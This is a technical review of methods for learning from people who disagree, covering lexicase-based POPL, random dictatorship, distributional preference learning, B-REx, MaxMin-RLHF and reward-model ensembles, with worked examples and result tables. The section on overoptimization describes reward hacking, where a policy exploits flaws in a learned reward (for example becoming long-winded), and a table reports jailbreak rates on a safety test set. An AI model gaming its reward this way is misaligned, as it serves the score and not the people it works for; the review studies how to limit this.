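The change from near-certain survival to near-certain loss is abrupt. For a group's specialists to have a 95% chance of lasting G generations, the population needs about ln(20G)/q members, which comes to 7.6/q for 100 generations. If the group accounts for 1% of the contested comparisons, the population needs about 760 members. The formula ignores mutation noise, which can spoil a specialist's copies, so a larger population is safer if every copy receives noise.

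An earlier experiment by other researchers fits the formula well. It used 100 objectives that all contradicted each other, with 512 candidates and 50,000 generations. Lexicase selection kept specialists for about 40 of the objectives. Shahbandegan and Dolson predict between 35 and 46, depending on whether all the specialists must survive together or just any given one. Non-dominated sorting, the method NSGA-II uses, kept specialists for about 90. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) also found that larger populations kept more specialists, up to the largest size it tried, 5,000 candidates.

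If a specialist disappears, only noise can bring it back. Once every candidate fails all of a group's contested comparisons, the skip rule ignores those comparisons, and selection no longer favours the group. The first mutant that passes even one of them will win whenever that comparison comes first, so the specialist can return in steps. However, this may take many generations if the specialist differs from the survivors in many weights. An archive like the one Guo and colleagues used avoids the wait. For each stored comparison that few candidates pass, a program could save one candidate that passes it, and put that candidate back in the population if every current member fails the comparison.

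### Influence follows answers, not people

Because q counts comparisons, people who answer more have more influence. If 90 right-handed people give 10 answers each and 10 left-handed people give 90 each, each group has 900 answers and half the selection events. Someone who wants more influence can answer more questions or open several accounts. Answers on pairs that everyone judges alike don't count toward the share, so the choice of questions also affects who has influence.

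The remedy is to choose the order by drawing a person at random, then one of that person's answers. Each person then has the same chance of going first, however many answers they gave. This requires an anonymous identifier for each person but no group labels. It doesn't stop someone from opening several accounts.

### The resemblance to random dictatorship

Voting theorists have studied a very similar rule called random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite option. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) defines it as choosing each option with a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. If 51% of people prefer X and 49% prefer Y, the rule chooses X 51% of the time, whereas a policy trained to maximise a single learned reward would choose X every time. Random dictatorship also limits manipulation, since a group that lies about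 its ranking can't raise the probability of its favourite above the group's share of the population.

With one contested pair and the same number of answers from everyone, lexicase selection gives each side exactly the share of places that random dictatorship would. With three options, the two methods can differ. Suppose half the people rank three options x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x. Nobody ranks y first, so random dictatorship never chooses it. If instead half rank them y, x, z and half rank them z, x, y, random dictatorship chooses y half the time. The pooled comparisons are identical in both cases, because people split evenly on every pair. If all six possible rankings are in the population, lexicase selection gives each of them a sixth of the places in both cases, so the rankings with y on top get a third.

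Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can reproduce random dictatorship from pooled pairwise shares alone. Their method instead works out which population shares are possible. In particular, the share of people who rank an option first can't be larger than the smallest share that option wins against any other. In the example, this means at most 50% of people rank y first, which is true in both cases but doesn't tell them apart.

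Identifiers also remove this difficulty. A program can draw a person, filter by all of that person's answers, then draw others in turn to break any ties. This is a form of random dictatorship, and it is more vulnerable to slips than the batches with a threshold described in the previous section.

### POPL's test with two utility functions

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested whether POPL finds specialists in three experiments with two groups each. The simplest one has no robot or sequence of actions. Each item is a number a, and its utility is

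- a, if a is below 0.8;
- 2az otherwise,

where z is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, with equal probability. Both groups prefer higher numbers below 0.8. Above that, utility jumps to at least 1.6 for the group with z = 1 and falls to zero for the group with z = 0. One group's favourite item is therefore the highest number available, while the other's is just under 0.8. If the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the groups disagree on 32% of random pairs, those with one item on each side of the threshold.

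The alternative method was Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or B-REx. It also produces many reward functions, but samples them according to how probable they make the full set of answers under the Bradley-Terry model. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues picked one reward function for each group from each method's results. POPL produced a good function for each group. B-REx produced one only for z = 1, and the function picked for the other group failed to rank the items below 0.8 above the rest.

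This is a useful demonstration of the mechanism. The results are curves without accuracy figures, so they don't show how often the search would succeed if repeated. The search was also never likely to lose a group, because each group had half the contested comparisons.

### POPL's door and robot-arm tests

In Minigrid, an agent has to reach a goal quickly and can go through a top or bottom door. One group prefers the top door and the other prefers the bottom one. The preference data came from the action probabilities of trained policies. POPL found policies for both doors, while the alternative, MultiCPL, found none for one of the groups.

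MultiCPL trains 500 policies by gradient descent, but they all start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same pooled answers. Unsurprisingly, they end up alike, as the separate reward networks did in the *PB²* experiments. This makes MultiCPL a weak baseline. A stronger one would train each policy on a different small set of comparisons, or on a single person's answers.

The Metaworld experiments used a simulated robot arm that presses a button or reaches for a point. One group wanted speed, so its reward function subtracted points for every step before the arm reached its goal. The other wanted safety, so its function subtracted points for fast joint rotation. Each function also included the other group's penalty at a hundredth of the weight. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues recorded 600 demonstrations from policies at different stages of training, cut them into segments of 150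 steps, and had a trained policy for each group rank the segments.

Over 10 random seeds, POPL's best policy for each group tended to do better than MultiCPL's. Its compromise policy, the single policy that did best across both groups, also tended to be better than MultiCPL's. In one run of the button task, POPL's policies also beat policies trained only to imitate the demonstrations.

These are the best policies from a whole population, and picking the best favours any method with varied results. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 500 is on average about three standard deviations above the mean. Doubling the standard deviation would then raise the best score by about three of the original standard deviations, even if the average policy were no better. To test whether variation alone explains the results, one could compare POPL with a population of the same size made by adding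 random noise to the imitation policy.

All three experiments used two artificial groups of similar size whose answers contained no slips. They also used group information at the end. In Minigrid, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues picked the top 10 policies for each known group, and in the synthetic test they used a small set of answers from one group. The experiments show that POPL can learn specialists without labels in at least some easy cases, but not that it can find a minority of 2% or that a user can find the right specialist without help. Repeating the synthetic test with shares of 10%, 2% and 0.5% would take little computing and be much more informative.

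### Matching a candidate to a user

The simplest way to serve a new user is to ask them some questions and pick the candidate that agrees with the most answers. In the synthetic test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a number of answers equal to 2% of the training set. With 2,000 training comparisons, that would be 40 questions, which a patient person could answer, but with 100,000 it would be 2,000 questions.

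The number of questions a user needs to answer should depend on how many kinds of candidates there are, not on the size of the training set. If only two specialists remain and the user makes no mistakes, one contested question, on which the specialists disagree, is enough. If the user answers 10% of questions wrongly, the majority of their answers to five contested questions points to the wrong specialist only 0.9% of the time. In the synthetic test, five random pairs would all be uncontested 15% of the time, so a program should ask about the pair that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, as in the section on linear rewards.

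In a large population, some candidates will match a user's first few answers by luck, so it is safer to group candidates with similar records first and choose a group, or to average over the best few. A program can also weight every candidate. If it assumes that users make mistakes 10% of the time, each additional answer a candidate matches multiplies its weight by nine. After rescaling the candidates' scores to the same range, the program can use their weighted average as the user's reward function.

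### Finding a compromise

Some systems need one candidate for everybody. Suppose one specialist passes 95% of the first group's comparisons and 40% of the second's, another does the reverse, and a third candidate passes 65% of each. The third has the lowest total, but it serves each group better than the other group's specialist does. To find a candidate like the third, one can calculate each group's pass rate separately and choose the candidate whose lowest rate is highest.

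Shahbandegan and Dolson warn that lexicase selection is bad at keeping compromises. In their example of choosing a car by price and quality, lexicase selection with graded scores would keep only the cheapest car and the highest-quality one. Compromises have a better chance with pass/fail comparisons. If the population contains two opposite specialists and a compromise that passes a random half of each group's comparisons, the compromise wins about a quarter of selection events. Its chance shrinks if the population also contains many near-copies of the specialists that together pass almost everything the compromise passes. If a compromise is the goal, it makes more sense to search for one directly once the specialists are known.

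Without group labels, the specialist reward functions can represent the groups. A program can score each possible behaviour with every reward function in the population and choose the behaviour whose low scores are highest, for example by comparing 10th percentiles. The 10th percentile can ignore a specialist that makes up only 5% of the population, but clustering similar reward functions and weighting each cluster equally avoids this. Sometimes no compromise exists, as in the Minigrid task, which has no middle door.

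### Noticing that a group is missing

A search can stop representing a group's preferences without any obvious sign, because the average pass rate barely changes. The easiest check is to list the stored comparisons that no candidate passes. A few of these are probably labeling mistakes. If many come from the same people, or all concern the same subject, the population probably lacks a specialist.

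When several people have judged each pair, one can also compare how the people split with how the candidates split. If 10% of people prefer a handover on the left but no candidate does, the candidates are missing a group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains reward functions to make the two splits match. It proves that a small set of reward functions can be enough, and that the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error in the splits.

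A set of candidates can reproduce how people split on every pair without matching the preferences of the individual people. In the example with x, y and z, all six rankings together give an even split on every pair, but people hold only two of them. Detecting this requires several answers from each person. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking whether a model predicts individual people's answers and preserves the correlations between their answers to different questions, as well as the rates of disagreement. One practical check is to choose a candidate for each person using half of their answers and test it on the other half. People whose chosen candidate does no better than chance may belong to a missing group.

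The next step is to collect more answers from the missing group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which AI simulators answer most comparisons on people's behalf, more accurately for some people than for others. Its method uses a limited number of human answers where they most help a chosen group and poorly represented people. Human answers for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training on simulated answers alone and training on true ones. In a lexicase search, extra answers would also give the missing group more selection events, so the link between a group's number of answers and its influence is useful here.

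### Clustering people and protecting the worst-off

If the data records who gave each answer, finding groups doesn't require evolution. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts people into groups while training one reward model for each group. The program assigns each person to the reward model that makes their answers, taken together, most probable. It then retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Someone has to choose the number of groups in advance. Since the program assigns all of a person's answers to one model, it can't combine one person's view on cups with another's on scissors.

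Chakraborty and colleagues then train a single language model to serve everyone. At each step, they find the group with the lowest reward and improve the model for that group. They compared this method with training on one reward model, using GPT-4 both to simulate 60 users in two groups and to judge the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat those of the starting model, first for one group and then for the other.

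| Test | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of groups | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Second pair | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Third pair | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The minority clearly did badly when the single reward model learned from ten times as many majority users as minority users. In a separate test, such a model's accuracy on the minority's answers fell from 70% with equal groups to 42% at 10 to 1, which is worse than guessing. But the clustering for MaxMin used equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The second group gained eight, two and three percentage points in that column, but each figure comes from only 50 prompts and has a standard error of about seven points.

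Protecting the worst-off group is also technically difficult. Adding 100 to all of a group's rewards changes none of the Bradley-Terry model's predictions, but it can change which group appears to be worst off. The program therefore needs a common zero point, such as each group's average reward for the starting model's responses. A very small group, or one made up of careless answers, can also determine the result, since the rule ignores group size.

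### A weighting for each person

People don't always fall into a few groups. Someone may want short answers and a formal tone, while someone else wants short answers and jokes. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared base functions:

reward for person i = λᵢ₁φ₁ + λᵢ₂φ₂ + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ

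Training starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. A standard matrix decomposition gives rough weights and base functions, and gradient descent refines both. For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, which is the linear case from the background section. The program chooses the questions whose answers it can predict least reliably. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Using more than six base functions helped little.

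Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers, more real people than most work on this subject has used. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs of responses, and the method learned their weights from the first 15. In the other 15, volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The base functions came from simulated users with simple tastes, so better ones might improve this result.

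The method needs many people to judge the same pairs, and few public datasets provide this. Shenfeld and colleagues had to fill gaps in one dataset of real people's answers with simulated ones. A population search can use pairs that only one person judged, but it returns separate specialist reward functions, and none of them may fit an unusual combination of tastes.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fill the gaps between specialist models by averaging their weights. They train one model for each of several known reward functions, all from the same pretrained model, and the user can then choose the proportions of the average without more training. On two summarisation tasks, these averages gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as training a new model for each mixture of rewards. The method doesn't find out what the groups want, so the reward functions have to come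 from somewhere else, possibly from a population search. The models also have to share a starting point, because averaging models trained from scratch usually doesn't work.

### Learning from anonymous answers

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026) introduced P3L, the closest recent alternative to POPL. Like POPL, P3L can learn without knowing who gave each answer. A network first turns each trajectory into a list of numbers. For every comparison, the program subtracts the rejected trajectory's list from the preferred one's. It then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most, and keeps each direction and its opposite as possible preferences. A new user's answers determine how much weight each direction gets.

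The printed formula for these weights averages the fit over the user's answers instead of adding it up. If one direction gives each answer a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%, the first gets four times the weight of the second, whether the user has given five answers or fifty. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities would give a ratio of 1,024 after five answers. This may partly explain why accuracy in one task was about 90% with few answers and hardly rose with more.

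Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated users, including some who each wanted a robot arm to do a different kitchen task, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. They measured how well the learned rewards predicted new answers and how often a policy trained on those rewards did the right task.

| Number of kitchen tasks | Prediction, anonymous | Prediction, identified | Success, anonymous | Success, identified | Success, single reward |
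|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 33% | 83% | 27% |
| 3 | 83% | 84% | 24% | 80% | 18% |
| 4 | 72% | 78% | 5% | 66% | 0% |

With three tasks, the anonymous and identified versions predicted answers almost equally well, but the robot succeeded more than three times as often with the identified version. This is further evidence that a reward function can rank stored trajectories correctly and still train a bad agent. POPL's reward experiments didn't test for this risk. Kalra and colleagues didn't include POPL in their comparison, so it's unclear which method works better with anonymous answers. The results suggest that recording an identifier for each person is worth the effort whenever privacy allows.

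### Who decides in a shared system

A personal assistant can use a different candidate for each user, but a robot on a hospital ward can't move quickly for one patient and slowly for another when they share a room. Someone has to decide whose candidate the robot uses, and the comparisons alone don't determine that choice.

Suppose that, compared with a slow robot, a fast one gives 90 people one unit of welfare each but frightens the other 10, who each lose five. Majority vote chooses the fast robot, and so does maximising total welfare, which is 40 units higher with it. A rule that protects the worst-off chooses the slow one. Random dictatorship chooses the fast one 90% of the time, so the frightened people each lose 4.5 units on average. If they each lost 20 units from the fast robot instead, maximising total welfare would choose the slow one, but majority vote and random dictatorship would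 give the same results as before because they ignore how strongly people feel.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine total welfare with a limit on harm. It assumes that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of features, as in a linear reward. One list of average effects then captures everything about a system that matters to people's welfare, and a limit on anyone's loss becomes a linear constraint. In the first version of the example, limiting each person's loss to three units would allow the fast robot 60% of the time. The paper also proves that under random dictatorship nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, which isn't generally true of rules that use the strength of people's preferences.

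Such a limit requires knowing how much people gain or lose, and the pass test discards that information. A Bradley-Terry fit doesn't really supply it either, because it measures how consistently someone chooses, and a person may choose consistently between two things that hardly matter to them. For a shared system with serious effects, it would be better to ask people directly how much a bad outcome would harm them, even though some may exaggerate.

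Random choice seems reasonable for music in a shared room, where everyone gets a turn, but it is less suitable for a robot near people, who need to predict what it will do. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a jury of reward models, each fitted to one person's answers, with a democratic step to filter them and a procedure for updating the jury. A population of specialists could also serve as a jury, but votes shouldn't be proportional to each specialist's number of copies, which partly reflects who answered the most questions.

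Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues warn that serving every group can reinforce prejudice when prejudice is what separates the groups. Lexicase selection keeps a candidate that fits prejudiced answers as readily as one that fits left-handed people's answers, so someone has to examine what each specialist would do before deciding whether to use it.

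## Comparison with a single averaged reward model

"A single averaged reward model" can mean three things. Pooling puts everyone's answers into one dataset and fits one reward model to them. Output averaging trains several reward models, scores each item with all of them and takes the mean score. Weight averaging merges several trained models into one by averaging their parameters. Pooling determines how the reward model handles disagreement between people. Averaging outputs or weights mostly evens out accidental differences between training runs, and most systems that do so train every model on the pooled answers, so pooling affects them too.

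### Pooling ranks items by Borda count

A pooled model has to give each item one score even when people disagree about it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their Borda count, the average probability that an item wins against another, if every pair of items is equally likely to come up and the model can give any item any score. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

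The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the model's predicted win probabilities for each item add up to the same total as that item's win shares in the data (apart from a small correction if the fit penalises large scores). An item with more wins must therefore have a higher predicted total, which only a higher score can produce.

The synthetic utility from POPL's test with two equal groups shows the consequences. Both groups value item a at a if it is below 0.8. From there up, one group values it at 2a and the other at nothing. The average utility is therefore a throughout, and item 1 has the highest average. With items spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Borda counts are different:

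- An item below 0.8 beats all lower items, which are a share a of the total. It also wins half its comparisons with the fifth of items at 0.8 or above, which adds 0.1. Its count is a + 0.1, or about 0.9 for an item just below 0.8.
- An item at 0.8 or above beats all lower items for half the people. For the other half, it loses to everything below 0.8 and ties with the other worthless items. Its count is (a + 0.1)/2, or 0.55 for item 1.

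A pooled model thus ranks items 1 and 0.45 equally, and an agent trained on it would settle on an item just below 0.8. The scores Siththaranjan and colleagues learned in their experiment closely followed the Borda count. Nobody chose the rule of avoiding items that half the people find worthless, though it may be sensible.

The order also depends on which other items are in the pool. If the items are spread between 0.75 and 1 instead, the count is 0.6 for an item just below 0.8 and 0.7 for item 1, so the order reverses even though nobody's preferences have changed. This matters for language models because the data changes as the model does, whereas an election has fixed candidates, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes.

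An option can also win a majority vote against every other option and still not rank first under Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. Option x is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Option y is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the remaining 10%, all of whom get nothing from x. Option z is worth 2 to everyone. A 60% majority prefers x to each of the other options, and x has by far the highest average value. But y wins 40% of votes against x and 90% against z, an average of 65% compared with 60% for x, so the pooled model ranks y first.

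Pooled data can give a different result under a different voting rule. A classifier can learn what share of people prefers each item in a pair, and counting majority wins from those shares, as the racing algorithm does, would put x first.

No rule can always recover average utility from pairwise preferences. Suppose one option is worth 0 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest. The answers split evenly, as they would if the second option were worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, but its average is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. A population of reward models has the same problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which measures how far alignment methods fall short of the best average utility, notes that randomness in answers can reveal how strongly one person feels. In pooled data, however, disagreement between people can look the same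 as randomness in one person's answers.

Pooling works well for ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. If the hidden context affects every item like the same kind of random noise, the pooled model ranks items by average utility. The model is more vulnerable to deliberate misreporting, because someone who prefers x to y and y to z can help x by claiming to prefer z to y.

### A distribution for each item

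Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a remedy. It trains one network on the pooled answers, but the network outputs a range of scores for each item. In one version, it gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

The categorical version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. Training makes the recorded answers as probable as possible, as usual.

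Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to cut down a stop sign. The network assigns μ = 0.5 and σ = 1 to a harmful answer, because people who judge helpfulness like it and people who judge safety don't. It assigns μ = 0 and σ = 0.3 to a refusal. The harmful answer has the higher mean, and the formula predicts that 68% of judgments favour it. But its 1st percentile, μ − 2.33σ, is −1.83, compared with −0.70 for the refusal, so ranking by a low percentile puts the refusal first.

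The network can also be used to detect when a dataset mixes different views. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items rather than from the spread within each item. With the normal version, this share was 89% for answers about helpfulness and 77% for answers about harmlessness, but 53% for the two combined.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues object that separate distributions don't record which person holds which view. Suppose a cleaning robot has time for two of three rooms. One person values A and B at 1 and C at 0, while another values A and B at 0 and C at 1. Every room has the same distribution, half 0 and half 1, so the network can't distinguish cleaning A and B from cleaning B and C. Cleaning A and B gives one person 2 and the other 0, while cleaning B and C gives each of them 1. A population with one reward function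 per person can score both plans and find the fairer one.

This advantage applies to robots but not when each item is a complete chatbot response, as Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires candidates that match actual people, which lexicase selection doesn't guarantee, as the example with cups and scissors showed.

### Sampling reward functions by probability

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced B-REx, the method compared with POPL in the synthetic test. B-REx learns from ranked demonstrations and, like POPL, changes only the last layer of a network. It takes a random walk through the possible weights for that layer. If a small change makes the recorded preferences more probable, B-REx accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided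 by the old one. Reward functions that fit the preferences better therefore appear more often in the sample.

Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 reward functions in five minutes on a laptop. They used the sample to put confidence bounds on how well a policy performs. These bounds help detect policies that exploit errors in the reward.

The sample represents uncertainty about a single reward function that everyone is assumed to share. Suppose two groups each give 100 answers to contested questions and always disagree. A specialist that gives each of one group's answers a probability of 90% and each of the other's 10% has a likelihood of 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰. A reward function that is indifferent on all these questions has a likelihood of 0.5²⁰⁰, which is about 10⁴⁴ times as high, so the random walk will practically never visit the specialist. This ratio grows with more data. Lexicase selection would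 instead give each group's specialist half the places.

### POPL's test on a language model

POPL's largest experiment used a dataset in which people had judged some pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A model could often infer the goal from the prompt, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite goal. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63% of the time when it judged by the same goal. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on data that did not specify which goal applied to each pair.

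The safety test has 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair has one safe and one harmful response, and the jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward function scores the harmful one higher. A separate test measures how often the reward function's choice of the more helpful response matches people's.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues started from the standard reward model, evolved its last layer, and drew 100 reward functions from the final population. They also ran B-REx on the same layer. They took the figures for the other methods from results published by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

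| Method | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy | Jailbreak rate, low percentile | Accuracy, low percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% | – | – |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% | – | – |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% | – | – |
| Distributional, normal | 30.5% | 68.4% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% | 13.4% | 66.2% |
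| B-REx | 28.3% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 66.1% | 15.0% | 65.7% |

POPL's average reward was higher for the harmful response in 33 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was 2.1 percentage points lower. This is better than a crude trade of helpfulness for safety, since choosing at random between the combined model and the harmlessness model for each pair could achieve the same jailbreak rate but would lower helpfulness accuracy by about 6.6 points.

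The evidence is still weak. If the two models' errors were unrelated, a gap of 14 pairs would be less than two standard errors, and a test would need about 460 pairs to have a good chance of detecting it. The table also has only one figure per method, with no repeated runs. Each pair had one response from ChatGPT and one from Claude, so a reward function that gave higher rewards to one chatbot's style could score well or badly for reasons unrelated to safety.

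The low-percentile columns aren't directly comparable, because Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used the 10th percentile for POPL and B-REx, while the distributional results come from the 1st. The difference between 15.0% and 13.4% is three pairs, so the test doesn't show which method is safer.

### How percentile scoring works

A low percentile is useful only if the reward functions share a common zero point. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues subtract each function's median score on the training responses from its scores. Suppose a population has 80 reward functions that value helpfulness, each with a median of 5, and 20 that value safety, each with a median of 102.

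| Score | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 80 helpfulness functions, raw | 4 | 7 |
| Each of 20 safety functions, raw | 103 | 98 |
| 10th percentile, raw | 4 | 7 |
| Each of 80 helpfulness functions, minus median | −1 | 2 |
| Each of 20 safety functions, minus median | 1 | −4 |
| Mean, minus median | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10th percentile, minus median | −1 | −4 |

With raw scores, the 10th percentile doesn't reflect the safety functions because all their scores are close to 100. After normalisation, the safety functions give the harmful answer its lowest scores, so ranking by the 10th percentile selects the refusal. Ranking by the mean selects the harmful answer either way, because subtracting a constant from all of a function's scores doesn't change the difference between the two answers' means.

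Normalising by the median alone leaves differences in scale between the reward functions. If the safety functions' normalised scores were a tenth as large, they would be 0.1 for the refusal and −0.4 for the harmful answer. The 10th percentile would then be −1 for the refusal and −0.4 for the harmful answer, so the harmful answer would again score higher. Dividing each function's scores by their spread on the training responses avoids this.

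B-REx's accuracy of 50.4% is no better than guessing, and percentile scoring may be the cause. If the sampled weights spread evenly in every direction around their average, the 10th percentile score is roughly the average score minus a penalty that grows with the length (norm) of the feature vector, which may have nothing to do with helpfulness. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues don't investigate the cause, so other explanations are possible.

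### POPL's average is itself a single reward function

POPL's 17.6% comes from averaging 100 reward functions, so it can't show that averaging is harmful. The differences from the standard model are which reward functions went into the average and how the program found them.

In this experiment, the average is even equivalent to one ordinary reward model. All 100 functions share the same frozen features φ and differ only in their final weights, so

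(w₁·φ + … + w₁₀₀·φ) / 100 = ((w₁ + … + w₁₀₀) / 100)·φ

A programmer could average the weights once, discard the population, and get exactly the same rankings. The standard architecture could therefore have represented the model behind the 17.6% result, but its training produced a different last layer. The difference may come from lexicase selection, the pass test, or the additional training. Refitting the last layer by gradient descent on the same data would help separate these explanations, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues don't report doing this.

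Only the percentile score needs the whole population, because the lowest scores can come from different functions for different responses. Using this score reduced the jailbreak rate from 17.6% to 15.0%, a change of five pairs.

### Overoptimization and ensembles

Ranking a fixed set of responses is easier than guiding a policy that is optimized for high scores. Overoptimization occurs when a policy's score on the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of its behaviour falls. It is also called reward hacking, especially when the policy exploits a specific flaw. For instance, a chatbot may become long-winded because the reward model gives long answers higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that a reward model has to be reliable in the regions that optimization reaches, which may be far from the data it fits well.

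Christiano and colleagues averaged the outputs of an ensemble of reward models in 2017. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. Two common and more cautious methods are to take the lowest score or to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose five models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another 2.8. The first response wins on the mean, 3 to 2.8, because of one unusual model. The second wins on the lowest score, 2.8 to 2. The second also wins if we subtract half the variance from the mean, because the first response's variance is 4 and its score falls to 1.

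Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) compared these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of people. They trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences, using the same data for each but different random starting weights and data orders. They then used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses per prompt, and took the large model's score as the true quality of the chosen response.

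With correct labels, all three rules improved final quality by up to about 30% over using a single small model. With 25% of labels wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%, although the mean, unlike the two cautious rules, started to overoptimize. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning instead, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

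Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models in the same way on about 50,000 comparisons and found that they gave the same response widely different scores. Some of that variation may be harmless, since adding a constant to all of a model's scores changes none of its predictions. It is therefore safer to measure disagreement on the difference between two responses' scores than on raw scores. In the *PB²* experiments, by contrast, separately trained reward networks differed so little that the agents behaved alike.

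Banerjee and Gopalan limit a policy's changes more strongly where the reward estimates vary more. In a simulation where some estimates were much more uncertain than others, this reduced the standard deviation of the policy's true return from 0.13 to 0.04 without lowering its average. When the estimates were similarly uncertain, it made little difference.

### Averaging weights

Running ten reward models takes about ten times the computation of running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights into a single model, which takes no more computation to run than any one of them. The reward models must all start from the same pretrained language model, as with rewarded soups, but they differ in the order of the data, the learning rate and sometimes the exact checkpoint.

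Weight averaging can also be less affected by wrong labels than output averaging. In a simplified model, suppose each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the outputs of many runs scales the feature's contribution by p. Averaging their parameters scales it by p², because the part that detects the feature and the part that uses it are averaged separately, and each is scaled by p. A general pattern that 90% of runs learn is then scaled by 0.81 instead of 0.9, while an accidental one that 20% learn is scaled by 0.04 instead of 0.2.

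Ramé and colleagues observed the same tendency when they swapped 25% of the training labels. Averaging two models' weights matched the wrong labels less often than averaging their outputs, and was more accurate on summaries from other language models. In POPL the two kinds of averaging give the same result, because all candidates share the same feature detectors.

A summarising policy trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. The judge was the AI labeller that had produced the training preferences, so the test measures how well the policy matched that labeller's preferences, not people's. Weight averaging discards the disagreement between members and keeps any bias they share. If each model scores long summaries higher, so will the merged one. The p² rule might also suppress patterns that come from a small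 group, although Ramé and colleagues didn't test this.

### Errors that every member shares

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that errors shared by every reward model in an ensemble limit what averaging can do, because adding more models doesn't remove them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a learned reward is close to the true reward on the starting model's responses, the gain from optimizing the learned reward carries over to the true one. It also calculates how quickly an ensemble's average approaches the true reward.

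Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for this. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their test, four judges were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be better, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all the others.

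Afrin and Shihab also prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If all five judges score a response two points too high, they agree perfectly, and their scores look the same as if the response deserved those points. Subtracting the variance therefore doesn't protect against shared errors. Only outside evidence can help, such as new human answers or a program that checks solutions.

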